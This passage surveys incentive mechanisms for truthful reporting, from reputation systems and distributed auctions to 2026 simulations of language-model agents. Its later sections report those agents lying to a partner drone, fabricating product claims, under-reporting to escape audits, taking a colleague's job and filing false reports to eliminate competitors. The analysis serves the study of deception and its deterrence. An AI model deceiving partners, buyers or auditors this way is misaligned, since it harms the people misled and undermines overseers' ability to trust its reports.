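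Jurca and Faltings prove that no reputation mechanism can guarantee a truthful report from a buyer who trades with the seller only once, if both parties are rational and know each other's payoffs. A seller might cheat only this buyer and treat everyone else honestly. The other buyers would see the same behavior as from a seller who is always honest, so their reports wouldn't help. The seller could then get a false confirmation from the cheated buyer with any bribe, however small. The same holds if both parties know in advance how many times they will trade. In the last trade, the buyer has no future trades to protect, so the seller can bribe them to report falsely. Both parties know this, so the seller can also bribe the buyer in the second-to-last trade, and so on back to the first.

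For parties who do keep trading, the 2007 article argues that collusion between provider and client only helps them settle on an equilibrium sooner, which it calls "rather desirable". That may be true for the two of them, but it is less reassuring for a third party who relies on the record, because the pair could settle on the equilibrium with occasional cheating and constant praise.

An accomplice could also pretend to buy something. Since CONFESS returns both fees when the reports agree, a fake sale costs nothing and still earns a positive report. Jurca and Faltings describe a version of this problem in which a provider cheats real customers, then uses fake identities to hide the complaints among invented transactions. They suggest charging for each transaction or for market entry, but note that this also makes honest trade less efficient.

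### A buyer who threatens to complain

Suppose the seller has delivered the goods and the buyer demands money to confirm it. A complaint would cost the seller $75 and the buyer only $1, so the buyer could demand a large payment. In a single trade, the seller can ignore the threat, because carrying it out would cost the buyer $1 and gain the buyer nothing. But a buyer who trades repeatedly can build a reputation for carrying out threats, much as it can build one for honesty.

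Neither the 2004 papers nor the 2007 article models a buyer who asks for money. The technical report by Jurca and Faltings comes closest, with "crazy" buyers who are willing to complain about good service. A seller who expects such a complaint may falsely admit to cheating even though it delivered, because in the table this gives it −30 instead of −35. Jurca and Faltings reply that the seller would need very unnatural beliefs to do this, and they leave the mechanism unprotected against it.

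The 2007 article has a better answer. It considers malicious clients who gain something from a complaint, such as a payment from a competitor. If every ordinary client reports good service correctly, the first false complaint identifies that client as malicious. From then on the provider makes no effort for that client and refunds each order, which produces a neutral report. The client can do no more damage and might as well leave. This defence would not have worked in the original CONFESS, where every admission produced a negative report.

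However, a client who can easily change names can do the same under each new name. Malicious clients can also hide among ordinary ones who complain by mistake. In the pizza example, the provider earns 0.19 per order and loses 2.5 per negative report, so it will keep serving a client as long as false complaints follow no more than 7.6% of orders. A malicious client can come close to that rate if the provider believes ordinary clients make that many mistakes. Jurca and Faltings recommend reducing mistakes by giving clients better reporting tools or by asking them to report only bad service.

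A client could use a threat to extort a refund. In the model, a refund cancels the trade, so the client gets the money back but goes without the service. A real customer who has already eaten the pizza would have both the meal and the money. The provider would still rather refund 1 than lose 2.5, so the customer could get a free meal by making a threat, though perhaps only once.

### Quality that only the buyer can judge

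A translation agent can verify that it sent the finished file but may not detect that it used the wrong term for the buyer's industry. If the buyer notices the error, the agent honestly reports success, the buyer honestly reports failure, and CONFESS fines them both.

Jurca and Faltings rule out this case by assumption. In 2004 they assume that the buyer perfectly perceives what the seller did, and in the hotel paper they assume that all guests would agree on a hotel's quality if they had enough information. The 2007 article allows for accidents such as traffic, but it assumes that the provider always learns of them and sees exactly the same quality as the client. They list monitoring errors as an open problem.

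The first example shows how much error the mechanism can tolerate. If buyers honestly complain about a fraction x of the deliveries that the seller believes were fine, the seller earns 40 − 75x on average by delivering. Cheating and admitting it still earns 30. So once x exceeds about 13%, the seller earns more by cheating and admitting it, even when all buyers are honest. Asking the seller first helps only with failures that the seller can see.

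### Comparing buyers with each other

If the seller can't see the quality the buyer received, another buyer's experience may be a better comparison. In *peer prediction*, each buyer's payment depends on how well their report predicts other buyers' reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) developed the method for products whose quality is the same for every buyer, though each perceives it with some error.

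In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a poor one. A buyer who has a good experience should therefore put the chance of another buyer having a good one at 71%, and a buyer who has a bad experience should put it at 54%. Paying buyers for agreeing with each other would not work, because even a disappointed buyer expects the other to be satisfied.

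Peer prediction turns each report into the forecast it implies, 71% or 54%, and scores that forecast against what the other buyer reports. The score can be the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to that report. If the other buyer is honest, a disappointed buyer scores −0.69 on average by telling the truth and −0.75 by claiming a good experience. The marketplace can add a constant so that nobody has to pay. Miller and colleagues already warned that the method might fail for sellers, who can vary their service from one buyer to the next.

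Witkowski (2012), in *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, proved that comparing buyers' reports with each other fails to elicit honest feedback in the basic setting. The seller chooses how much effort to make for each buyer, and everyone knows how often it will cooperate. Suppose it cooperates with 80% of buyers, and a buyer has a good experience 90% of the time if it cooperates and 20% if it doesn't. Each buyer then has a 76% chance of a good experience. A buyer who has a bad one learns only that the seller cheated them or that something went wrong in the post, so the next buyer's chance is still 76%.

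Satisfied and disappointed buyers thus have the same expectations about the other report. Because a buyer's payment depends only on the two reports, both buyers expect the same difference in pay between reporting "good" and "bad". Both would have an incentive to report honestly only if that difference were positive for the satisfied buyer and negative for the disappointed one, which is impossible.

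Witkowski restores a truthful equilibrium by assuming some probability that the seller is a committed type who always cooperates. One buyer's good experience then makes this type slightly more likely, which also makes a good experience more likely for the other buyer. He proves that suitable payments exist if and only if the prior probability of the committed type is strictly between 0 and 1. Unlike CONFESS, this works with buyers who trade only once, but the marketplace must know an upper limit on what they could gain by lying, because a bribe larger than it allowed for would still succeed.

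Any positive prior works in theory, but a small one requires large payments. With a 10% prior in the example above, a satisfied buyer puts the probability of another good experience at 77.6%, and a disappointed buyer puts it at 76.6%. The payments have to rely on that one-point difference. To outweigh a $1 gain from lying, the cheapest scheme pays each buyer about $45 if both report "good", $153 if both report "bad" and nothing if they disagree. The average payment is about $35 per report, and it rises to about $340 with a 1% prior.

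Such payments create a new reason to collude. If two buyers agree to always report "bad", each collects $153 and neither gains by deviating. Jurca and Faltings had raised this objection to earlier payment schemes of this kind in their technical report, saying that such schemes were open to collusion and made lying an equilibrium too.

The scheme also requires the marketplace to know the seller's behavior precisely. If the marketplace calculates payments on the assumption that the strategic seller cooperates 80% of the time, but buyers know the true rate is 82%, even a disappointed buyer earns more by reporting "good". Witkowski planned to relax this requirement in later work, so that the marketplace would need only bounds on such probabilities.

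## Information passed on by a neighbour: local distributed mechanisms

In CONFESS and peer prediction, everyone who files a report has dealt with the seller. But an agent may also depend on facts about parties it never deals with, which it can learn only from a counterparty that could distort them. *Designing Local Distributed Mechanisms* (Hirvonen and Ranjbaran, 2024) studies auctions in which the price a winner pays can depend on such a fact. The 2026 revision examines when the bidders could run the auction themselves, checked only by their neighbours.

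### A price that depends on a stranger

The auction allocates something that neighbours cannot use at the same time. For example, two radio transmitters that interfere with each other cannot both send at once. The winners must therefore form an independent set, a group containing no two neighbours. Each agent privately knows what a place in the set is worth to it and announces a bid. A greedy rule selects every agent that outbids all its neighbours, removes those neighbours, and repeats with the remaining agents.

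Winners pay their critical price, the lowest bid at which they would still have won. Suppose agents A, B and C stand in a line and bid 5, 7 and 4. B wins and pays 5, because any bid above 5 would have won (leaving ties aside). If the place is worth 7 to B, it gains 2. Bidding 20 would win the same place at the same price, and bidding less than 5 would lose it. If the place were worth only 3 to B, it would still have to pay 5 to win, and would lose 2. So B does best to bid its true value, whatever the others bid. Critical prices have this effect under any selection rule in which raising a bid never turns a winner into a loser, a result known as Myerson's lemma.

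Now add an agent D, which bids 9 and whose only neighbour is A. D wins and blocks A whatever B bids. B still wins, but it could now have won with any bid above 4. B's price therefore falls to 4, although its neighbours and their bids are unchanged.

B's price can also depend on agents further away. If an agent E next to D bids 12, E removes D, so only B blocks A and B's price goes back to 5. If another agent next to E bids 15, B's price drops to 4 again. Hirvonen and Ranjbaran keep such chains short by allowing only a limited number of different bids.

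To find its price, a winner asks each lower-bidding neighbour whether another winner blocks it, then pays the highest bid among those that say they are not blocked. This takes only two rounds of messages, but B has to rely on what A reports about D. In the 2024 version, a trusted network does the calculations and carries the messages, so agents can lie only about their own values. Hirvonen and Ranjbaran justified this restriction on the grounds that, without further assumptions, nobody can verify that agents pass on information correctly.

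### What a neighbour can report

Removing the trusted network gives agents more ways to cheat. Shneidman, Parkes and Massoulié (2004), in *Faithfulness in Internet Algorithms*, point out that participants who control the message paths and the computation can manipulate any step, not only their declared inputs. Their paper calls a system faithful if self-interested participants do best when their observable behaviour matches that of the suggested software. Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, had already developed a way to prove this property and applied it to routing between networks.

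In Hirvonen and Ranjbaran's revised model, neighbours check each other, and a deviation is detectable if what at least one neighbour sees is inconsistent with the algorithm. If A claimed a place after B had outbid it, B would know at once, because it has both bids. But if what each neighbour sees could have come from an honest agent, no neighbour has anything to report, even when their combined observations would expose the lie.

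Reports become useful if we also assume that neighbours cannot forge evidence of a deviation and receive a payment for reporting one. In the deterrence condition given at the start, unforgeable evidence makes the false-accusation rate f zero, and the payment brings r, the chance that a witness reports truthfully, close to 1. Deterrence then depends mainly on q, the chance that a counterparty sees the relevant outcome, which is zero for an undetectable deviation.

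Paying agents to report violations creates its own problems. If the fine is 20 and the reward is 25, an agent and an accomplice can stage a violation and share a profit of 5. If the reward is 15, a cheat can offer the witness 16 to keep quiet. Setting the reward equal to the fine removes both temptations, but a cheat whose only witness is an accomplice then loses nothing, because the pair gets the fine back as the reward.

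### Why some algorithms cannot be repaired

Some algorithms let an agent lie without any neighbour being able to detect it. Hirvonen and Ranjbaran call this problem cross-dependence. Roughly, how an agent fares against one neighbour depends on information about others that the agent itself passes on. They prove that self-interested agents cannot be relied on to run such algorithms, and their examples include two algorithms that would otherwise be attractive.

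The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the set with the highest total value and charges each winner for the loss its presence causes the others. If A bids 5, B bids 7 and C bids 4, it selects A and C, who are worth 9 together, rather than B. But A and C are not neighbours and know of each other's bids only through B. Suppose B can send them different messages, and tells A that C bid 1 and tells C that A bid 2. A and C then each calculate that they are worth 6 together, so both withdraw in favour of B and agree that B should pay 6. B gains 1 from a place it should not have had. A and C have each seen exactly what an honest B would have sent if the other's bid had really been that low.

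B could not do this if A and C had to receive the same message, because each would then see its own bid misreported. The mechanism in the other example is harder to fix this way. It ranks agents by their bid divided by their number of neighbours, so that an agent that would displace many others needs a higher bid. Suppose an agent with four neighbours values a place at 12, which gives it a score of 3. Its strongest rival among them bids 8 and has two neighbours, for a score of 4. If the agent declares all four neighbours, it has to bid more than 16 to beat the rival. If it declares only two, any bid above 8 is enough. It bids 12, pays 8 and gains 4. The critical price doesn't prevent this, since it is calculated from the false neighbour count.

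Each of the four neighbours knows only about its own link, so when the agent declares two neighbours, none of them has seen anything that contradicts it. A penalty for declaring two neighbours would also punish agents that really have two. The four could expose the lie by combining what they know, but they would need a way to reach each other that doesn't run through that agent. The protocols for spreading news in repeated games address this problem.

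An agent can also invent links. In *Cheating by Duplication*, Afek, Rafaeli and Sulamy (2017) study agents that create Sybil identities. Such an agent uses one name on some of its connections and another on the rest, and its neighbours cannot tell this from a larger network. Afek and colleagues prove that if agents know nothing in advance about the network's size, no algorithm for combining everyone's private inputs into one common result gives them sufficient reason to follow it. Like Laclau and Benso, Afek and colleagues have to assume a 2-connected network.

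### Comparing neighbours in pairs

Hirvonen and Ranjbaran avoid cross-dependence by using pairwise comparisons between neighbours. To win, an agent must beat each neighbour that is still in the contest. If it claims to have won but lost one of these comparisons, the neighbour it lost to knows, and a single witness is enough. Under the rule based on the number of neighbours, by contrast, nobody sees that the total is wrong, because each neighbour sees only a piece of it and that piece is correct.

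The trusted version of the auction gives each agent a number, called a colour, that differs from its neighbours' numbers. When two neighbours make equal bids, the one with the lower number wins. Agents that had to assign these numbers themselves would all want low ones. Afek and colleagues show that agents with preferences over colours cannot be relied on to colour a network if they don't know an upper limit on its size.

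Letting agents draw their own random numbers does not work either. In *Distributed MIS Algorithms for Rational Agents using Games*, Salevemula and Pai (2025) describe a standard algorithm in which each agent draws a number between 0 and 1, and the agent with the lowest number in its neighbourhood wins. An agent can announce 0 every time and claim it drew that number by chance. If every agent does this, nobody wins and the algorithm never finishes.

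The revised auction therefore has neighbours generate random bits jointly. Suppose F and G are tied. Each sends the other a bit at the same moment, and they combine the two by exclusive-or, so F wins if the bits differ and G wins if they match. Whichever bit F sends, its chance of winning is one half as long as G chooses at random. The same is true for G, so neither gains by choosing its bit instead of drawing it at random. Both see both bits, so the result is a shared outcome.

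If F can wait for G's bit before sending its own, it can win every time. Hirvonen and Ranjbaran, like Salevemula and Pai, assume that all agents send their messages in synchronised rounds. Two AI agents on the open internet could instead exchange sealed commitments to their bits and then open them. They would also need a rule for an agent that refuses to open its commitment after seeing that it has lost. Salevemula and Pai have such a rule for their own games, in which an agent that sends no valid move loses to one that does.

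Pairwise contests can be slow when many agents are tied. An agent tied with five neighbours wins all five coin flips only once in 32 attempts on average. Three agents that are all neighbours of one another can also beat each other in a circle, which happens a quarter of the time and leaves no winner. Salevemula and Pai use rock-paper-scissors between neighbours, and because those games can also end in ties, an agent with five neighbours wins all of them only once in 243 attempts on average.

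The faster algorithm has each agent play only one neighbour. The agent's rank is calculated by combining its own string of random bits with a string signed by that neighbour. If it sends 00 in the hope of the lowest rank and the neighbour sends 10, its rank is 10, the third lowest of four. The agent must then relay the neighbour's signed string to all its other neighbours, so that they can calculate the rank themselves. It cannot alter the string without invalidating the signature, and if it withholds the string, the others give it the worst possible rank. But the agent chooses which neighbour to play, so an accomplice could supply whatever string produces the lowest rank.

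### Who vouches for the price

The comparisons have already settled who wins, but the auction still has to find B's price, and B still cannot see D. A has already lost when it tells B whether another winner blocks A, so its answer can change B's bill by 1 but not A's own result. Within the model, A therefore has no reason to lie, but no strong reason to tell the truth either. Hirvonen and Ranjbaran assume that agents prefer cooperation, and that preference matters for A's answer.

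A can also check what B pays. It knows its own bid, and because it deals directly with D, which is two steps from B, it can see for itself whether D is present. If D were absent and B paid only 4, A would know that the price should have been 5.

This leaves B exposed to A in ways that a single auction doesn't capture. If the two compete for a place every day, A may want B to pay more and so deny that D blocks A. D could refute this only if it saw the answer. A and B can also collude when D does not exist. A claims that an invented neighbour blocks it, B saves 1, and they share the saving. A signed notice from the blocking winner would stop A from inventing a win for a real agent, but A could still use a false identity it controls unless B already knows who is on the network. Salevemula and Pai assume that every agent knows the identity and public key of every other.

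### What honest play costs

Ruling out cross-dependence can exclude much better allocations. For example, if one agent bids 10 and has ten neighbours that are not linked to each other and bid 9 each, the greedy rule selects only that agent, for a total value of 10. VCG and the rule based on the number of neighbours would both select the ten neighbours, for a total of 90. Hirvonen and Ranjbaran prove that the greedy rule always achieves at least 1/Δ of the best possible total, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has. They also show that, in large networks, algorithms in which information travels only a short distance can improve on this guarantee by at most about a factor of log Δ. In this example, though, the loss comes from giving up the rule based on the number of neighbours because agents could lie to it, not from a need to look far across the network.

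The guarantee of honesty is also weaker than in the trusted version, where bidding truthfully is best even if the other agents bid foolishly. When agents run the auction themselves, following the algorithm is an ex-post Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is best for each agent whatever the others' private values are, provided the others follow it too. For instance, if G always sends 0 in its coin flips, F does better to send 1 than to choose at random. The guarantee covers only agents that deviate alone, so it does not cover a bribed witness.

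Afek and colleagues simply assume that an agent which detects cheating abandons the algorithm, even if it would gain by carrying on. Salevemula and Pai make this response worthwhile in itself. In their model, an agent gains something by winning properly, while losing and aborting are both worth zero. If an agent takes a place it did not win, its neighbours can abort, which cancels the cheat's gain, and they lose nothing by doing so. Following the algorithm is then an agent's best choice at every stage, even after earlier deviations, whatever it believes about the parts of the network it cannot see.

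The algorithm provides that stronger guarantee without payments, but it also takes no bids, so it produces a valid set of winners without trying to find a valuable one. Neighbours must be able to see each agent's final choice, since otherwise every agent could take a place and tell its neighbours that it had not. Aborting does not make a loser worse off, so a spiteful loser can use it against an honest winner. Salevemula and Pai show that no agent gains from doing so, which is weaker protection than a penalty.

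## Language-model agents that misreport to a partner or buyer

The results so far concern players who work out which action benefits them most and then take it. Language models may instead lie when they gain nothing, ignore a penalty that should deter them, or follow an instruction that costs them money. Three simulations from 2026 gave such agents the chance to deceive a partner, a supervisor or a buyer, and two of them added a check.

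### A partner who depends on one agent's word

In the auction, B's price depended on what A said about D, whom B could not see. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents in a similar arrangement. Two simulated drones explore a grid whose cells are worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. Each round, a coordinator sends one drone, the relay, a list of four cells with their true values. The relay passes the list to its partner, which has no other information about the cells. The partner picks a cell, and the relay then picks from the rest.

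Both drones have instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second. Since the partner picks first, an honest relay usually has to leave the best cell to the partner. In one round, the relay reported a cell worth 1 as worth 2, and a cell worth 2 as worth 0. The partner took the cell worth 1, which left the better one for the relay. The team scored 3 points, as it would have with honest reports, so only the partner lost. In a later round, the relay described a cell worth 2 as a hazard worth −1.

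Huang and colleagues ran a single condition eight times, with relays reporting 16 values in each run. Of the 128 reported values, 72 (56.25%) were false, and the false share ranged from 37.5% to 75% across runs. The study had no second condition for comparison.

The coordinator also knew the true values, but it received only the relay's own account of what it had told the partner. If the partner had forwarded the relay's message to the coordinator, a simple comparison with the true values would have exposed every false one. The partner could have detected fewer of them by itself. A real drone would find on arrival that its cell was worth 1 instead of 2, but it would never visit the cell whose value the relay had understated.

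Huang and colleagues attribute the lies to the relay's mixed incentives and to the partner's inability to check. Their design can't separate the two, because both were present in every run. Separating them would require some relays rewarded only for the team's score and some partners that could see the values. The pattern of errors does suggest a motive. The most common false reports turned a 2 into a 1 or a 1 into a 2, as would be expected if the relay was trying to get the better cell without arousing suspicion. But without a control group, it is hard to say how many of the 72 false reports were mistakes.

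The relay could gain about a point per round and faced no penalty, so the experiment shows how agents behaved without a deterrent but doesn't measure how much one would have helped. The rate may also depend heavily on the model. In another of the paper's experiments, a warehouse agent lost points while it waited for work and could avoid this by taking over a colleague's job. Gemini 2.5 Flash took over the job in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o mini in none.

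### Random audits of a trader's claims

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) adds a check to an exchange between two agents running on GPT-4.1. A Trader proposes financial trades, and a Risk Manager approves or rejects them. The Trader knows whether a trade is a hedge or a speculation and whether it stays within the agreed risk limits. The Risk Manager sees the proposal and four claims in a fixed format, which cover the Trader's intent, two risk limits and the Trader's confidence. If the Risk Manager approves a bad trade, the Trader gains at the expense of the side the Risk Manager is meant to protect.

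The Risk Manager audits a random share of proposals by comparing the claims with the simulation's true values, and rejects any proposal that fails. Let V be the Trader's gain from getting a bad trade approved, L the penalty if an audit catches it, and p the probability that this happens. If honest and false messages cost the same to write, honesty pays at least as well when

p(V + L) ≥ V

This is the earlier deterrence condition for a party that also loses its gain when caught, with V in place of g and p in place of q × r. An audit replaces the witness, so p cannot exceed the share of proposals audited. The published inequality also includes the cost of writing each message, but with the wrong sign. It implies that a false message is harder to deter when it costs more to write, whereas the paper's payoffs imply the opposite. The error has little effect because the messages are about 17 words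 long.

Bańka and Chudziak varied the gain and the penalty while auditing 30% of proposals. Each row of the table covers 1,000 episodes, and the last column gives the share of approved trades that broke the limits.

| Incentives | V | L | Detection needed | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| Temptation | 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| Punishment | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

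When 30% of proposals are audited, a misreport has at most a 30% chance of being caught. In the first two rows, a Trader that followed its payoffs should therefore have misreported whenever it had a bad trade, but bad approvals stayed below 0.5% in both. They also stayed below 1% in the baseline when the Risk Manager audited nothing. These results fit better with GPT-4.1 seldom trying to get bad trades approved than with Bańka and Chudziak's conclusion that audits restrained the Trader. They also write that unaudited Traders deceived more when the temptation was strong, but all the temptation results they report come from runs with 30% audits.

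The share of audits that failed is slightly better evidence of a response. It was 20% both in the baseline and under temptation, and 17% under the heavier punishment. However, this share is not a rate of lying, because an audit fails if any claim it checks breaks a limit or contradicts another claim. A Trader who openly admits to exceeding a limit may therefore fail.

In a second test, each audit checked one, two or all four of a message's claims, and bad approvals stayed at about 1% or less in every case. Bańka and Chudziak infer that the threat of a spot check on one claim is enough to deter. But audits of a single claim never failed, while audits of two failed 22% of the time and audits of all four 26%. If 26% of messages contain at least one bad claim, checking one claim at random should fail at least 6.5% of the time. Strong deterrence could explain the absence of failures, but then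 checking two claims should have deterred at least as well. It seems more likely that a single check could not detect the problem, perhaps because some contradictions only show up when two claims are compared. In that case, bad approvals were rare under single-claim audits even though those audits missed the bad claims.

The structured claims themselves made a large difference. In about half of the episodes, the trade was within the limits but close to them. The Risk Manager approved more than 96% of these trades when the Trader sent claims. Without claims, it approved 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited every proposal, because its rules required it to reject borderline trades it could not verify. The benefit of claims did not depend on auditing, as the two agents' combined payoff in these borderline cases was 1.64 per episode with claims and no audits, and 1.54 when every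 proposal was audited.

Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that their audits have perfect access to the truth and that each episode is independent of the others. The second limitation matters for deterrence because a Trader that never faces the consequences of an earlier lie can respond only to the description of penalties in its instructions.

### A penalty based on buyers' complaints

An online marketplace usually has no true values to check sellers' claims against. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that studied coding agents' reports) simulates a marketplace where language models write listings for products from real brand catalogues. Each merchant sees some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, and may add claims such as "waterproof" or "organic". The paper measures fabrication as the share of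 these added claims that the product's full catalogue record does not support, so it may count a true claim as false if the catalogue omits it.

Only the simulator has the full record. Buyers see listings and prices, and they bear the loss when they choose a product for a feature it lacks. Four language models that played buyers were easy to mislead. When shown an honest listing and a copy with one invented feature added, Gemma 3 27B chose the copy 80% of the time, and the other three chose it more often.

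The platform sees only the share of a merchant's buyers who complain. Some of them were misled, while others are satisfied customers who complain by mistake. The penalty, called CARP, reduces the merchant's reputation R, which runs from 0 to 1, by

c × (1 + λR) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the complaint rate, τ is the rate the platform tolerates, and c sets the severity of the penalty. If τ is 7.5%, the platform penalises a merchant with a 10% complaint rate only for the 2.5 percentage points above τ. The platform estimates τ from the merchants with the fewest complaints, which it assumes are honest, and adds a margin. A merchant with a lower reputation sells less, and its reputation recovers gradually if complaints stay low.

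The factor λ makes the penalty heavier for merchants with better reputations. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so the same number of false claims produces fewer complaints. They set λ at about 3.6, so for the same excess of complaints, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation left. The platform cannot measure how much scrutiny declines, so this value rests on an assumption.

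Yang and colleagues compared CARP with five other penalty rules and with no penalty, in markets of 30 merchants over five rounds. They ran 30 draws of the market with each of four models: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their welfare measure subtracts the share of buyers misled and the share of sales that honest merchants lose to mistaken complaints. CARP scored best with all four models. Part of the benefit came from moving buyers away from dishonest merchants, which protects buyers even if those merchants keep lying.

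Honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, 96% under three standard reputation rules, 91% under a constant penalty with no tolerance, and 89% under CARP without its tolerance. But CARP's perfect result depends on the simulation's assumption that satisfied customers complain at the same rate whatever they buy. A real merchant whose products are hard to assemble might get mistaken complaints from 10% of buyers, and would then be penalised every round for honest listings.

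Small merchants are also at risk. Suppose satisfied customers complain by mistake 5% of the time and an honest merchant makes 20 sales per round. Two complaints exceed the 7.5% tolerance, and the merchant gets at least that many in about 26% of rounds. Rounds without complaints don't make up for this, because the penalty never falls below zero. The penalty is also steepest at the top, so a merchant with a spotless record loses the most from one unlucky round. A rival could trigger the penalty deliberately by placing a few orders and complaining about them, much like the malicious clients that Jurca and Faltings considered.

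The penalty can also miss dishonest merchants. A merchant that knew the exact rule could fabricate just enough to keep its complaints at the tolerated rate. Yang and colleagues calculate that this would mislead 2.3% of buyers under their standard assumptions, or 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complained. Language models told to try this did it poorly, fabricating 47% to 77% of their added claims and losing their reputations, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers.

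A more basic problem is that buyers can complain only if they notice they were misled. Yang and colleagues say that buyers often cannot verify product attributes, yet in their simulation complaints rise automatically with the amount of fabrication. A buyer will find out in the rain that a jacket was falsely described as waterproof, but may never find out that cotton was falsely described as organic. In that case, the false claim will draw no more complaints than the shop agent's claim to have checked for fraud.

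### Whether the models responded to the penalty

Yang and colleagues ran a further experiment, with four groups over six rounds, to test whether the penalty changed what merchants wrote. Merchants in every group saw their reputation and sales each round. Their instructions said that sales depended on reputation but not that false claims would lower their reputation.

The first group faced no penalty. The second faced none either but sometimes received a neutral note asking it to review how it organised its listings. The third received the same neutral note and faced the CARP penalty. The fourth faced the penalty and, after its reputation fell, instead received a note saying that its reputation and sales had fallen, whatever it had changed in its last listing was hurting it, and it should reverse that change. In one version of the experiment, a reminder of this lesson stayed in place for the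 remaining rounds.

Neither the neutral note nor adding the penalty had much effect on fabrication, even though merchants facing the penalty could see their reputation and sales fall. Only the fourth group, which had the lasting reminder, changed its behaviour. Compared with the second group, its fabrication rate was 57 percentage points lower for Gemma and 62 for Llama, the two open models, and 17 points lower for GPT-4.1 mini and 34 for Gemini. Without the lasting reminder, merchants began to fabricate again once their reputation recovered.

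Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because merchants lied when there was no penalty and stopped when lying reduced their sales. But the note also included an instruction to reverse their last change, so they may just have been following it. A fifth group that received the same note without losing any reputation could have distinguished between these explanations. The merchants' stated reasoning doesn't settle the question. In the fourth group, merchants blamed a fall in reputation or sales on one of their own claims in 62% to 80% of their explanations, but the note had already supplied most of that reasoning.

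The note could also lead an honest merchant to remove a true claim if mistaken complaints lowered the merchant's reputation just after it added that claim.

Telling merchants about the penalty in advance had a weaker and less consistent effect. In one test, merchants were told in their instructions every round that claims they could not back up would lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer sales. Merchants who also faced the penalty often repeated this reasoning, but about half of their added claims were false, compared with 6% to 31% for merchants who received the note.

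In a separate test with no actual penalty, Yang and colleagues told merchants to beat their competitors and tried six ways of asking them to be honest. With no request for honesty, the models fabricated between 82% and 99% of their added claims. Only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty reduced the rate substantially, and only for two of the models. With that warning, GPT-4.1 mini still fabricated 48% of its added claims and Gemini 43%, while Gemma and Llama stayed at 81% and 72%.

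One possible explanation is that the models do not work out the incentives, but would respond to them if they did. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with five Qwen and DeepSeek models. A model answers a question, then rates from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input influenced its answer. An auditor with a limited budget changes one part at a time and checks whether the answer changes. The model loses points for the squared difference between its rating and the measured influence.

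If the auditor mostly checks the parts the model calls important, the model can avoid being checked by calling nothing important. Suppose two parts each have a true influence of 0.5, and the auditor can check one of them with three trials. A model that reports honestly loses 0.083 points on average, because three trials measure influence imprecisely. A model that reports zero for both parts isn't audited and loses nothing. If the auditor instead picks the part at random, reporting zeros loses 0.333 points on average, so honesty is better. The auditor therefore has a reason to choose what to check without regard to the agent's claims, as Bańka and Chudziak's Risk Manager did when it picked proposals at random.

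When Zhang and colleagues listed the expected payoff of each possible report, the models nearly always chose the most profitable one. They hid the influences under the first audit rule and reported them truthfully under the second. Given only a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. Picking the largest number from a list is easy, so this result doesn't show that the models would respond to penalties in a longer task. It does suggest that they have more trouble working out the payoff from the rule than acting on a payoff they can see.

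These experiments give little evidence that an audit or a reputation penalty alone will deter current language models from misreporting. The Trader seldom got bad trades approved, with or without audits, and the merchants kept making false claims even as their sales fell. Warnings helped with some models, and a specific instruction after a loss helped with all four in the marketplace. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models than the other two groups that studied checks, but the newer models also mostly failed to work out the best report from the rule alone. For now, a penalty may work better through the operator, who can see that sales are falling, identify the false claims as the cause and change the agent's instructions.

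## Language-model agents that report each other

Buyers' complaints in Yang and colleagues' simulated marketplace followed a fixed formula. When the complainants are also language models, they may accuse an innocent competitor, make a mistake or stay silent, so someone has to check both their reports and the conduct they describe. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) compares several ways of deciding which reports to act on.

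### Competitors who can have each other removed

Ye and Steinhardt built three environments in which agents compete for a limited reward. In the social environment, each agent advertises a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best. In the chatbot environment, two agents answer the same request and five simulated users choose the better answer. In the fishing environment, each agent takes up to 100 fish per round from a lake that starts with 3,000, and the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 100. Written rules forbid deceptive advertising, harmful answers and unsustainable fishing, among other things.

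Any agent may report another and give a reason. An agent that the platform removes earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds. Chatbot agents see their last opponent's answer and fishing agents see everyone's catch, but social agents see only the 4 to 16 most popular posts from the previous round. Competitors may therefore never see a deceptive post that attracts few votes.

Half of the agents in each run are good and half are bad. In the main experiments, they all run on versions of Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model. Some bad agents are fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these environments. Others get one of three prompts: an instruction to win at all costs, a hint that they could use the rules to eliminate competitors, or an explicit instruction to file reports for that purpose. The good agents are either fine-tuned on good advice and secure code or given a friendly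 prompt with an instruction to report violations.

The bad agents broke the rules and also misused reporting. In the social and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports, although nothing in their training or instructions suggested making false reports. One decided to report a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". In the fishing environment, their reports were mostly accurate. An agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish agent gains by having it removed. In the other two environments, removing an honest competitor is just as useful as removing a dishonest one.

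Some of the "false" reports may have been true. Ye and Steinhardt counted a report as false if GPT-5 mini, which read the target's actions and private reasoning afterwards, found no violation. They also had a stronger model judge the same agents, and GPT-5 mini had missed 20% to 24% of the violators the stronger model found.

### Four ways to treat a report

The simplest rule, Naive, removes every agent that anyone reports. When the bad agents were fine-tuned, it removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the social and chatbot environments.

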